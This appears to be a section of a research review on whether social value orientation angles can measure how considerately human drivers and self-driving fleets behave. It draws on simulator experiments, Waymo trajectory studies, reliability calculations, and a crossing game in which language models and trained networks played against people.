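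The keyboard experiment compares the roles more cleanly because the same 96 people played both. Even when neither party had an advantage in starting position or speed, the vehicle was more likely to go first. Pedestrians had more reason to be careful, because they lost 150 points in a collision while the vehicle's player lost only 100. The player who goes first has usually been moving faster, which lowers the angle under this formula. The same person could therefore look more considerate as a pedestrian than as a driver a minute later.

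### A trait or a description of a manoeuvre

These findings allow two interpretations. Drivers may have a lasting orientation that they express differently in different situations. Or the angle may summarise what a car did, such as going first or dropping back, and contain little else about its driver.

The two interpretations make different predictions about drivers observed repeatedly. If the angle reflects a trait, a driver who scores above average when merging should also tend to score above average when making room. Everyone's angle may still fall when they merge, as long as drivers keep roughly the same ranking. If the angle only describes the manoeuvre, a driver's past angles should add little to a prediction based on their role, right of way and head start.

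The Highway 101 and Shanghai results cannot show whether the fitted angle is a stable trait, because they compare different drivers in different encounters. A driver's trajectory from one pass combines the effects of the person and the situation, and a camera above an intersection rarely records the same person often enough to separate them.

The prediction errors on Highway 101 are only weak evidence that the angle is a stable trait. Compared with the egoistic game, using one fixed angle per merge reduced squared error by about two thirds as much as letting the angle change. Something about each merge therefore stayed fairly constant. It could have been the drivers' attitudes, but it could also have been the traffic density, the length of lane remaining or the size of the gap. Schwarting and colleagues also chose the fixed angle that best fitted the whole merge, including the movements it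 was then used to predict.

On present evidence, the second interpretation is safer for an angle from a single encounter, though the first could still be true of an average over many. Psychologists face the same problem with games. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues combined people's choices over several rounds with different payoffs, then compared the totals with those people's SVO and self-reported behaviour such as donating and commuting (*Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, 2020). A comparable study of driving would average each person's angle over encounters with different stakes.

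### Comparing questionnaires with driving

The most direct test would be to give drivers the Slider Measure, fit angles to their driving and compare the two. *Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study. The researchers connected a driving simulator at the University of Leeds to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. They paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians, had each pair meet 40 times, and recorded 1,279 encounters in all. Half took place at zebra crossings, where the pedestrian had priority, and half at unmarked places. The car was between 3 and 7 seconds away when a tone cued the pedestrian to step up to the kerb.

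Both participants imagined that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe. They completed the Slider Measure afterwards so that it wouldn't make them think about fairness while driving or crossing. As far as Kalantari and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether road users' SVO affects the outcome of their encounters, although the engineering work relied on that idea.

The study tested whether the difference between the two slider angles, the pedestrian's minus the driver's, predicted who would go first. The difference had no detectable effect (coefficient 0.007, 95 percent confidence interval −0.039 to 0.054, P = 0.74). But for a difference of 10 degrees, that interval ranges from a fall of about a third in the odds of the pedestrian going first to a rise of about 70 percent, so the study doesn't show that SVO has no effect. The time between the car and the crossing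 mattered far more, with each additional second multiplying the odds by about 6.

Two other results were slightly more favourable. Pedestrians with a higher slider angle than the driver hesitated longer, by about 0.18 seconds for every 10 degrees (P = 0.04). At unmarked crossings, pedestrians also tended to go first more often when the driver had the higher angle, as the theory predicts, but Kalantari and colleagues noticed this only in a follow-up comparison of two halves of the sample. The effect on how long drivers were delayed was just short of significance (P = 0.06), and its size is unclear because the printed coefficient lies outside its confidence interval.

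The sample made an effect hard to find. It contained no individualists or competitors, and the average slider angle was about 53 degrees for both drivers and pedestrians. That is well above the American panel's average of 24 degrees, and even someone who always wants the largest joint total can score at most 52.91. The participants may have answered generously because the money was imaginary, or the researchers may have calculated the angle differently. Either way, there were few selfish drivers to compare with the considerate ones. The drivers also saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres, which may have evoked little empathy.

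The pairs nevertheless behaved quite consistently. After accounting for the time gap, the type of crossing and the other measured factors, lasting differences between pairs made up 43 percent of the remaining variation in who went first and 53 percent of that in the driver's delay. The participants' SVO explained little of these differences. The study can't show how much of them came from the driver, because each driver met only one pedestrian and the two could get used to each other.

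Kalantari and colleagues report neither a fitted angle nor a simple correlation between a driver's slider angle and their driving. The recordings are public in Kalantari (2023), *Data for Who goes first?*, so another researcher could try to fit angles to the same drivers. A sample of 32 would probably be too small for a clear answer, because the correlation would have to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. The slider angle's correlation with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was only 0.24, and detecting a correlation of that size with 80 percent probability would take about 130 drivers.

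A larger survey, *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026), used the concept behind the Slider Measure. It showed drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia pictures of local roads and asked how likely they were to exceed the speed limit there. In the West Midlands, risky driving habits were less strongly linked to stated speeding among more prosocial drivers. In Athens, the link between speeding tendencies and stated speeding was mostly stronger among prosocial drivers. If SVO affects driving, its effect may therefore depend on local habits. The survey did not record any driving, so it doesn't show whether these drivers would behave as they said.

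No study seems to have directly compared slider angles and fitted angles in the same drivers. This matters for self-driving vehicles because only people can take both tests. If the two angles were unrelated even in people, there would be little reason to call a vehicle's fitted angle SVO. A good correlation would support using the name for human drivers, but would leave open whether the same calculation works for software.

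### What reliability means for a fleet

Retest correlations show whether differences between individuals persist, so they require individuals who differ. Self-driving cars running the same version of a driving policy differ little. One may have a dirtier sensor or more worn tyres, but any variation in their fitted angles comes mainly from the encounters each car happens to have.

If an analyst scored 1,000 such cars from 36 encounters each and then scored them again, the cars that scored as most considerate the first time would be no more likely than the others to do so the second time. The retest correlation would be close to zero. Treating the cars as individuals would therefore make the measure look unreliable, even though the 36,000 encounters together would give a very precise average for the policy.

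The sensible units are therefore driving policies, and versions of a policy when an update may have changed how the cars behave. Reliability is then the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between policies:

reliability = variance between policies / (variance between policies + variance between encounters / number of encounters).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance in fitted angle is 20 squared degrees between policies and 180 between encounters with the same policy. The standard deviations are then about 4.5 and 13.4 degrees. With one encounter per policy, reliability is 20 / (20 + 180), or 0.10. Averaging over 36 encounters per policy divides the 180 by 36, which raises reliability to 20 / (20 + 5), or 0.80.

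| Encounters per policy | Reliability | Typical error of a policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 13.4° |
| 9 | 0.50 | 4.5° |
| 36 | 0.80 | 2.2° |
| 171 | 0.95 | 1.0° |

Reliability also depends on which policies the analyst compares. If the policies were more alike, with a variance between them of 5 instead of 20, 36 encounters would give a reliability of only 0.50, but the typical error would still be 2.2 degrees. A regulator who wants to know whether a policy is above some minimum would therefore learn more from the error than from the reliability.

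The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and cover the situations of interest, which may not be true of recordings from one place. Suppose that 60 of the 180 units of variance arise because each policy has its own quirks at each junction, as when one policy is unusually hesitant at a blind corner. More recordings from that junction won't average out the quirk. If all 36 encounters come from one junction, the reliability of the score as a measure of the policy's general behaviour is 20 / (20 + 60 + 120/36), or 0.24. Six encounters at each of six junctions give 0.60, and one encounter at each of 36 junctions gives 0.80.

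A retest could easily fail to reveal this problem. If the analyst recorded another 36 encounters at the same junction, the quirks would reappear and the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.96. The scores would be an excellent measure of how policies behave at that junction, but they would still be a poor guide to how the policies behave elsewhere.

A car's role in an encounter can also distort the comparison. Suppose two companies use identical policies that behave like the Shanghai drivers did in encounters where the turning car waited, averaging about 11 degrees when turning and 1 degree when going straight. If one company's cars are turning in 80 percent of their recorded encounters and the other's in 20 percent, the first company's cars would average 9 degrees and the second's 3. That 6-degree gap is larger than the typical difference between policies in the example, and recording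 more encounters with the same mix of roles would only make it look more certain.

Some policies would change their angle by design. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could become more competitive when merging. Zhao and colleagues built a planner that uses an IPV of −22.5 degrees if the other driver seems clearly cooperative or the planner's own car has a head start of more than 3 seconds, and 45 degrees otherwise. Its average IPV would be about 11 degrees in a city where it uses −22.5 degrees in half of its encounters, and 31.5 degrees in a city where it does so in only a fifth of them, even though the software is identical. The analyst would therefore have to compare encounters in which the same part of the rule applies.

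A driving policy is easier to retest than a person because it normally stays the same until the company changes it, whereas a person's outlook can drift unnoticed. An analyst who knows the software version can measure the same policy twice and attribute any difference to the encounters. To detect the effect of an update, the analyst would compare the versions before and after it. With 36 encounters per version, the difference between their averages has a typical error of about 3.2 degrees, so a real change of 6 degrees could easily go undetected. With 100 encounters per version, the error falls to 1.9 degrees. If the company doesn't disclose when it updated the cars, the analyst may average the two versions and report an angle that neither has.

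## What do trajectories of deployed vehicles show?

Searches of research preprints, including work on Chinese robotaxis, found no SVO angle or IPV for a deployed self-driving fleet, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The evidence so far is indirect. Researchers have compared how automated and human-driven vehicles change lanes, cross intersections and turn near pedestrians, but have not estimated how much weight either gives to other road users' rewards.

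The data for fitting an angle does exist. Most of these studies use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second clips recorded by Waymo's cars in several US cities. It gives the position of every vehicle the sensors detected, ten times a second, and marks which one was the Waymo. Zhao and colleagues needed little more than that to fit an IPV to human drivers in Shanghai. Xiao Wen and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to Waymo's recordings in 2023, but to study the human drivers travelling behind the Waymo vehicles.

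### Cooperation in lane changes

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) comes closest to providing a score. It examines 7,636 lane changes extracted from the Waymo data, looking at two vehicles in each: the lane changer and the vehicle it moved in front of, called the follower. A Waymo was the lane changer in 533 cases and the follower in 1,706. In the other 5,397, both drivers were human.

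The researchers sorted the vehicles with k-means clustering, which divides cases into a chosen number of groups with similar members. They set the number of groups to two for each role and named the groups "cooperative" and "defective" after looking at their averages. The table includes some of these averages.

| Average | Cooperative group | Defective group |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer's time to change lanes | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
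| Lane changer's change in speed | −0.2 m/s | +1.4 m/s |
| Lane changer's angle to the lane | 4.1° | 6.3° |
| Follower's change in speed | −5.0 m/s | +1.5 m/s |
| Follower's hardest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

Waymo vehicles were in the cooperative group more often than human drivers in both roles.

| Role | Waymo vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Follower | 33.1% | 26.1% |

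The figure for human followers combines two situations. Among human followers, 25.5 percent were in the cooperative group when the lane changer was human and 32.5 percent when it was a Waymo, almost the same share as among Waymo followers. The fairest comparison is between followers who all had a human moving in front of them, and in that situation 33.1 percent of Waymo vehicles were in the cooperative group, compared with 25.5 percent of human followers. But the higher share of cooperative human followers when a Waymo changed lanes shows that the classification depends on the other vehicle, or on where and when it changes lanes, as well as on the follower.

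The labels also favor cautious driving. Cooperative followers slowed by an average of 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour). A follower who slows that much for a queue or a red light ahead would be in the same group as one who slows to make room. A follower who has already left a large gap, and so doesn't need to brake, would probably count as defective. Among lane changers, the cooperative ones are those who steer and accelerate gently, which a company might want for its passengers' comfort.

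Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are open to interpretation. They present the study as a demonstration of a method and advise against drawing conclusions from this dataset because of its inaccuracies. The percentages are therefore a first indication that Waymo's cars drove more gently than the people around them, but they don't measure the weight the cars gave to those people's interests.

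The sample also contains only completed lane changes, so it misses the least cooperative behaviour, when a follower prevents another driver from moving in. Suppose a follower closes the gap on nine drivers, who give up, and then brakes for a tenth. Only the tenth encounter enters the data, and the follower appears to cooperate every time.

### The rarity of social dilemmas

Chung and colleagues also asked how many of the lane changes were social dilemmas. They used the speeds and gaps just before each lane change to estimate each vehicle's payoff for the four possible outcomes (both cooperate, neither does, or either one does alone). To allow for drivers' mistakes, they assumed a quantal response equilibrium, as in Song's model of cut-ins.

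A lane change counted as a dilemma for a vehicle if the vehicle did better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection but still had a reason to defect. That reason could be greed, because it did even better by defecting against a cooperative partner, or fear, because it did worse by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear, Chicken involves only greed, and the Stag Hunt involves only fear.

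| Vehicle and role | Lane changes | Dilemmas for that vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, changing lanes | 533 | 18 (3.4%) |
| Waymo, following | 1,706 | 258 (15.1%) |
| Human, changing lanes | 7,103 | 251 (3.5%) |
| Human, following | 5,930 | 590 (9.9%) |

Overall, about 4 percent of the lane changes were dilemmas for the lane changer and 11 percent for the follower. Nearly all of these dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas or Stag Hunts. Only 33 lane changes were dilemmas for both, and both drivers were human in all of them.

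A score based only on such conflicts would have to discard most of the recordings. In the invented example, reaching a reliability of 0.80 took 36 encounters per policy. At the rates in the table, finding 36 dilemmas would take about 240 lane changes with a Waymo as the follower, or about 1,070 with a Waymo as the lane changer. A company with thousands of cars could easily collect that many, but a city with a few roadside cameras would find it harder.

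However, researchers can fit the angle to any encounter in which the best action for one party is not the best for the other, even if it isn't a social dilemma. For example, a single left turn across traffic limits the possible values of the oncoming driver's angle. The share of informative lane changes could therefore be higher than 4 or 11 percent. Some of the dilemmas, though, are poor evidence of concern for others. In a Stag Hunt, even a selfish driver cooperates if they expect the other driver to.

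The percentages are also less certain than they look, because drivers' choices don't reveal all the payoffs that define a dilemma. The table shows two invented sets of payoffs for a lane changer.

| Outcome | Payoffs A | Payoffs B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Only the lane changer cooperates | −1 | −1 |
| Only the lane changer defects | 2 | 0 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |

In both sets, the lane changer gains 1 by defecting, whatever the follower does. The model therefore predicts the same behaviour for A and B, and recordings of what drivers chose can't distinguish them. But A is a Prisoner's Dilemma, while B is not a dilemma, because in B the lane changer is better off when neither driver cooperates than when both do.

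Chung and colleagues' equations have this property. Which set the estimation produces depends on technical details, such as its penalty on large coefficients. The data can show how often a vehicle had a reason to defect, but not how often mutual cooperation would have left it better off. The same uncertainty affects their simulations, in which vehicles copied neighbours with higher payoffs and cooperation increased regardless of how many vehicles were automated.

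### Waiting at intersections

At an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, drivers have to work out between themselves who goes first. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, found 2,609 encounters at such intersections in recordings from Waymo and Lyft. Lyft had collected its data with 20 automated Ford Fusions in Palo Alto, California.

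The table gives the average time, in seconds, between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths met and the second vehicle arriving there.

| Encounter | Human after human | Human after automated | Automated after human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo data, crossing paths | 4.08 | 3.83 | 5.33 |
| Waymo data, merging | 3.97 | 3.43 | 4.73 |
| Lyft data, crossing paths | 4.68 | 3.85 | 7.35 |
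| Lyft data, merging | 4.62 | 3.33 | 7.08 |

When paths crossed, Waymo's cars arrived 1.25 seconds later than human drivers in the same data would have, and Lyft's 2.67 seconds later. Rahmani and colleagues describe this as conservative driving with a larger safety margin. Some of that margin protects the driver who crosses first if they stop unexpectedly. But once that driver has cleared the intersection, further waiting doesn't help them and delays anyone queuing behind the automated car.

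A car can raise its IPV just by keeping its distance, so the delay might still register as generosity in a fitted angle. Lyft's vehicles might therefore look more cooperative than Waymo's, although the main difference could be that Lyft's were more hesitant.

The study's preprint, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024), also reports how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before the point where the paths met. The table shows the average peak required deceleration in metres per second squared.

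| Encounter | Human after human | Human after automated | Automated after human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo data, crossing paths | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Waymo data, merging | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Lyft data, crossing paths | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Lyft data, merging | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Human drivers needed to brake harder when an automated vehicle went first than when another human did. The researchers introduced this measure partly as a sign of aggressive or selfish driving by the vehicle in front, but for automated vehicles they suggest that people braked late because they couldn't tell whether the car would yield. Both explanations fit the trajectories. An inverse method that assumes drivers are well informed would tend to attribute the braking to aggression or selfishness, and would give the automated car a lower SVO angle for being hard to read. The amounts are small, and the second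 driver had to brake anyway because every approach had a stop sign.

Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more than Waymo's, but the evidence is mixed. Lyft's cars needed to brake harder than Waymo's when a human went first, but on average, not significantly harder than human drivers in the Lyft data. A second test compared which vehicle had been on course to arrive first. Its results differed significantly for Lyft depending on whether the human or the automated car actually went first, but not for Waymo. The differences were 0.18 and 0.25 for Lyft and 0.13 and 0.15 for Waymo, on a scale from 0 to 1. With differences of this size, the Waymo results could only be so far from significant if the Waymo test used far fewer observations.

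The longer waits are better evidence that the two companies' policies differed, because they remain when each fleet is compared with the human drivers in its own recordings. That comparison partly accounts for the fleets driving in different cities. The result is encouraging for scoring policies, which works only if policies differ.

### Turning near pedestrians

*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) studied left turns at four intersections with traffic lights in Washington, D.C., filmed by 12 overhead cameras. The recordings contain 28 automated-vehicle trajectories, half of them incomplete. All followed the same route of four left turns in a row, which looks more like testing than a passenger service, and the study doesn't name an operator. The trajectories are therefore evidence of how automated vehicles drive in real traffic, but perhaps not of how a deployed fleet drives.

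One of the study's measures is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if they continued as they were. Near pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders, it was longer for the automated vehicles than for human drivers, and the automated vehicles generally began to slow down earlier. Another measure is the time between a vehicle's and a pedestrian's arrival at the point where they came closest. The automated vehicles looked worse on this measure, with more cases per vehicle in which the gap was under 5 seconds. A social value orientation angle that was higher for longer times to collision would tend to place the automated vehicles above human drivers, while one that was higher for longer gaps between arrivals would tend to place them below.

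Elayan and Kontar also looked for pedestrians who slowed down and then sped up again while a turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 cases, 14 with human drivers and 9 with automated vehicles. In several of the cases with automated vehicles, the pedestrian slowed even though the car was moving smoothly. Human drivers often braked visibly near the stop line, which may have shown pedestrians that it was safe to continue. The automated vehicles also entered a crosswalk 15 times while someone was still crossing. Elayan and Kontar report that human drivers did this more often, but give no number.

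The study also checked how often the automated vehicles met three conditions at once. The safety condition required more than 3 seconds to collision and more than 5 seconds between vehicle and pedestrian. The interaction condition required the pedestrian to keep a stable speed and not hesitate. The traffic condition required the vehicle to leave the intersection less than 4 seconds behind the one in front, without making the next driver's speed changes larger than its own. Of the video frames with an interaction, 1.63 percent met all three conditions, 27.65 percent met two, and 70.71 percent met one or none.

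The 1.63 percent figure is hard to judge because the study gives no equivalent for human drivers, who might do no better. The conditions also conflict, because a car that waits longer for a pedestrian is likely to fall further behind the vehicle in front. Any score faces this conflict. A car turning left affects both the person on the crosswalk and the drivers behind it, and an angle fitted only to the car and the pedestrian would treat every extra second of waiting as having no effect on anyone else.

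### How other drivers behave around Waymo vehicles

Some trajectory studies measure how other people behave towards automated vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026) compared the gaps that human drivers accepted when they cut in front of autonomous and human-driven vehicles. The gap runs from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind it.

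| Measure | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car moving in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median minimum distance | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

The typical gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of a Waymo, and the difference was similar among vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the very smallest gaps were rarer in front of a Waymo, so the study doesn't show that people cut in more dangerously in general.

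At least one of the distances must be wrong. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper separation during the whole lane change, which includes the moment of entry. The minimum therefore can't be larger than the gap at entry, yet both median minimums are. The minimum may have been measured between the cars' centres, which would add about a car's length, but the paper doesn't say so.

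The reported speeds are also contradictory. In one place, the Waymo is at least as fast as the car cutting in for 91.4 percent of the cut-ins, but in another, the car cutting in is typically 6.9 km/h faster. This matters because a gap of 7.6 metres is less alarming if the car in front is faster and pulling away than if the Waymo is catching up.

Even an accurate gap would be weak evidence of the Waymo's concern for others, because the other driver chose when to move. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that people may be exploiting the car's predictability, trusting it to brake, or using the extra room it leaves by keeping a larger following distance. However, using the same dataset, Chung and colleagues classified 61.4 percent of human lane changers as cooperative in front of a Waymo, compared with 56.9 percent in front of another human. People therefore seem to have moved in front of Waymo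 vehicles at shorter distances but more gently.

Other drivers' conduct can still distort a score for the Waymo. After a cut-in, the Waymo's speed fell by a median of 2.42 km/h, compared with 1.42 km/h for human drivers. The larger drop may reflect a smaller initial gap rather than a greater willingness to make room. A driver restoring a safe distance from 7.6 metres may need to slow down more than one starting from 9.6, even if both have the same objective. An analyst would have to compare cut-ins with the same initial gap and speeds before attributing the extra slowing to the Waymo's driving policy.

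### Old, smoothed and short recordings

Waymo built its dataset to train and test software that predicts movement. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined whether it is also suitable for studying behaviour in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* They found several reasons to doubt that it is, and these apply to most of the results above.

The first is the age of the data. The dataset has contained the same 103,354 clips since its release in 2021. Later versions added maps, camera data and laser scans, but no new driving. A comparison published in 2026 therefore describes cars running software from before 2021, and Zhang and colleagues note that the service in Phoenix has had substantial updates since then. At best, an angle fitted to these clips would describe a policy that Waymo no longer uses.

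The trajectories are also smoothed. Waymo estimates each vehicle's position at each moment from sensor readings taken both before and after that moment, which removes noise but can also flatten sudden movements. Rahmani and colleagues then smoothed the speeds again with a filter that mainly keeps changes lasting about 2 seconds or longer.

Smoothing can change an angle considerably. Suppose the discomfort of braking grows with the square of the deceleration. One second of braking at 4 metres per second squared then causes 16 units of discomfort, while two seconds at 2 metres per second squared cause 8, though both slow the car by the same amount. If smoothing turns the first into the second, the analyst measures only half of the driver's sacrifice, and by the scale formula a driver with an angle of 45 degrees gets a fitted angle of 26.6. Smoothing also makes a driver who forces someone else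 to brake hard look more cooperative, because the harm appears smaller.

Zhang and colleagues compared the Waymo dataset with driverless taxis filmed from a helicopter in and around Phoenix in January 2023. When a traffic light turned green, the taxis crossed about 2 seconds after the human driver in front of them, a shorter interval than any in the dataset. They also braked to a stop in ways that the dataset rarely or never contained. Of 38 such stops, 5 were very unlikely according to a model trained on the dataset. The researchers conclude that the dataset underrepresents hard braking and short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next).

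The Phoenix sample includes only 13 lane changes and 7 cases of a taxi following a human driver away from a green light. The lane changes differed from those in the Waymo dataset (P = 0.0086), but the test treated 2,600 comparisons from the same 13 manoeuvres as separate observations, so the true P-value is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues also say they can't separate the effects of newer software, a different city and different processing.

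One of their results suggests that newer software isn't the whole explanation, because human drivers differed too. In the Waymo dataset, the second driver in a queue crossed the stop line an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older study that used traffic cameras at three US intersections. Drivers further back in the queue also differed. Waymo's updates can't have slowed the human drivers, but the two datasets came from different roads and years.

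Each clip lasts twenty seconds, which is long enough for one lane change but too short to show how the same driver behaves at the next merge, so the dataset can't show whether a human driver's angle is stable. The dataset also leaves out much of the context. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis that found 71.7 percent of the traffic-light states unknown or missing in the raw data. Without them, an analyst often can't check whether a follower who slowed by 5 metres per second was making room for another car or stopping for a red light.

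The human drivers in the dataset are not a random sample either, since they appear only because a Waymo was close enough to detect them. Rahmani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiru Jiao and colleagues, which argued that such observation biases, along with differences between drivers, could explain why people seem to follow automated vehicles more closely. The same objection applies to a comparison of angles. If Waymo's cars spend more time on busy city streets than most drivers do, the people recorded around them will be on those streets too, and may give way more or less often than they would elsewhere.

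## Is a vehicle with a higher angle more cooperative?

A vehicle with a higher angle is more cooperative only up to a point. It gives more weight to other road users, but this doesn't always leave them, or traffic as a whole, better off.

Raising the angle above 45 degrees cannot increase the pair's total reward, because a driver at 45 degrees counts both rewards equally and so already picks whatever gives the largest total. Above 45 degrees, the driver will sometimes give up more than the other driver gains. Suppose that slowing down reduces an oncoming driver's reward by 6 units and increases a waiting driver's by 4. The oncoming driver slows down if their angle is above arctan(6/4), or about 56 degrees, so a driver at 60 degrees slows down and the pair loses 2 units.

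The other limit is that cooperation often requires two drivers to do different things. Where the road narrows to one lane, two cars block each other if both wait and collide if both go. The table gives invented rewards for such an encounter, with car A's reward first.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 / 3 | 7 / 10 |
| A goes | 10 / 7 | −100 / −100 |

At any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The angle only determines whether a driver prefers to go first or second. Going first is worth 10 × cos(φ) + 7 × sin(φ) to a driver, and going second is worth 7 × cos(φ) + 10 × sin(φ). A driver below 45 degrees therefore prefers to go first, and a driver above 45 degrees prefers to go second.

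Two drivers at 20 degrees may race for the gap. Two at 70 degrees may each wait for the other and end up with 3 units apiece, although both look very considerate. A driver at 20 degrees and a driver at 70 degrees agree on who should go first. Two drivers at exactly 45 degrees don't mind who goes first, so they need another way to decide, such as right of way or who arrived first.

### Complementary angles in a crossing game

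The keyboard experiment in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* studied this kind of encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The 96 participants played 3,456 games against each other in groups of three. In each round, two members of a group played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their opponent was.

Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent accelerating or braking, until the 50 ran out. The first to cross received another 50. If they collided, the vehicle's player ended with −100 points and the pedestrian's player with −150. When neither had a head start, they would reach the crossing point at the same time unless one of them changed speed.

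The scoring favours players who settle the order early. If one player accelerates for a second and the other holds a steady speed, they score 83 and 50, for a total of 133. If both accelerate for a second and one then brakes for a second, they score 83 and 17, for a total of 100. They lose 250 points if they collide.

The smoothest games, in which the two angles soon summed to 90 degrees, had the highest total scores. Typically one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated. In the games that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90 because both players were pushing ahead. The link between a sum of 90 and a high total comes partly from the scoring rule, which penalises changes of speed and so favours games in which only one player changes speed.

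Angles that sum to 90 degrees don't guarantee a good outcome, because the angle in this study describes a moment rather than a trait. Two players who have made equal progress and are both moving at the average human speed each have an angle of 45 degrees, and they could keep those angles until they collide.

The researchers treat complementary angles as one of three principles behind good coordination. The second is that the outcome should become predictable early, which they measure with a neural network that forecasts who will cross first or whether the players will collide. The third is that the player with the better starting position, or with less to lose in a collision, should usually go first.

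They then tested whether language models could use these principles. Five models, given only a description of the task, took over from human players at 6,924 recorded moments and mostly coordinated poorly. Three raised the predicted risk of a collision without becoming more likely to cross first. GPT-5.4-Mini lowered the risk but also became less likely to cross first.

Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the choices that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under four prompts. The networks then played against 24 new participants, who didn't know that all their opponents were software. The table shows approximate average scores, calculated from the published averages and ratios.

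| Person's opponent | Opponent's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 41 | 83 |
| Network given only the task | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Network that first predicts the person's next move | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Network that fears collisions more than it values crossing | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Network given the three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |

The network with the three principles achieved a total 43 percent above that of human pairs, and most of the gain went to the person. The collision-averse network also beat human pairs, by about 28 percent, so much of the improvement over people may come from avoiding collisions that sharply reduce the total. The three principles added a further 12 percent, but this comparison can't show how much of that was due to complementary angles.

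The prompt put complementary angles into practice by instructing the model to accelerate if the sum of the angles approached 180 degrees early in the game and to brake if it approached 0 later on. When the other player is too polite, the cooperative response is to go, which lowers one's own angle.

Complementary angles are not enough when both players use the same policy. When each network played against an identical copy, the versions without the principle about who has the advantage scored lower. Two identical players may both recognise that one of them should yield, but they also need a rule for which one. Self-driving cars that share a driving policy will often face this problem.

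### Competitive driving as a signal

Human drivers sometimes seem to lower their angle deliberately. In the Shanghai recordings, drivers who turned left ahead of oncoming traffic had a competitive IPV mainly when they had more time to spare. Zhao and colleagues simulated the same turn with a cooperative turning car (22.5 degrees) and a competitive one (−22.5 degrees) to see what these drivers gained from competing.

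With a head start of 2.5 seconds, only the competitive car crashed. With 3.5 seconds, both cars crossed safely, but the competitive one left a shorter time gap to the oncoming car. Driving competitively brought it almost no direct benefit in that case, since both cars made similar progress.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that drivers do it anyway to make clear that they will not yield, so the oncoming driver doesn't have to guess. Two findings from the recordings are consistent with this. The time gap between the two cars at the crossing point was not detectably different when the turning driver was competitive (P > 0.2), and the two drivers in an encounter were not both strongly competitive.

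The signalling explanation is plausible, but the recordings can't show what the drivers intended or what the oncoming drivers understood. The cooperative left turns were straighter than the competitive ones, and according to Zhao and colleagues, a straighter turn moves the crossing point away from the oncoming car. A simpler possibility is that a driver with several seconds to spare has little reason to cut the corner, and so gets a competitive score just for making an ordinary turn.

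The researchers also compared several planners for a self-driving car turning left through a line of five simulated oncoming cars. A planner that optimized only its own progress, and treated the other cars as moving obstacles, let all five pass. The planner that switches between a cooperative and a competitive IPV went ahead of the fourth car, whose driver was slightly cooperative. A planner that assumed everyone was selfish also went ahead of the fourth car, but almost forced it to stop. According to Zhao and colleagues, the switching planner caused less disruption because it showed its intention earlier, which gave the other car time to slow down smoothly.

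Such assertiveness requires a good model of the other driver. The researchers added the same switching rule to a planner that forecast the oncoming car's path separately from its own plan. In endless simulated traffic, that planner took narrower gaps than a version with a constant cooperative setting, but crashed in some of them.

### Always yielding, never yielding and responding

If cooperation depends on the other driver's behaviour, a car that always yields should be harder to deal with than one that responds to the other driver. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a virtual-reality driving simulator with 56 licensed drivers living in New York City. Six stopped because of motion sickness, and the other 50 finished the experiment.

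Each participant drove through four kinds of intersection without traffic lights and met a self-driving car at each one. The car matched the participant's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It then behaved in one of three ways:

- The responsive car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. It kept slowing down until the network judged that it could go.
- The yielding car slowed down, rolled towards the intersection at a low, constant speed, and then drove through.
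- The non-yielding car drove straight through.

After each of the 12 drives, participants rated their experience on five-point scales. The analysis covers the 544 drives in which they noticed the other car.

| Rating | Responsive compared with yielding | Responsive compared with non-yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | no significant difference |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
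| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |

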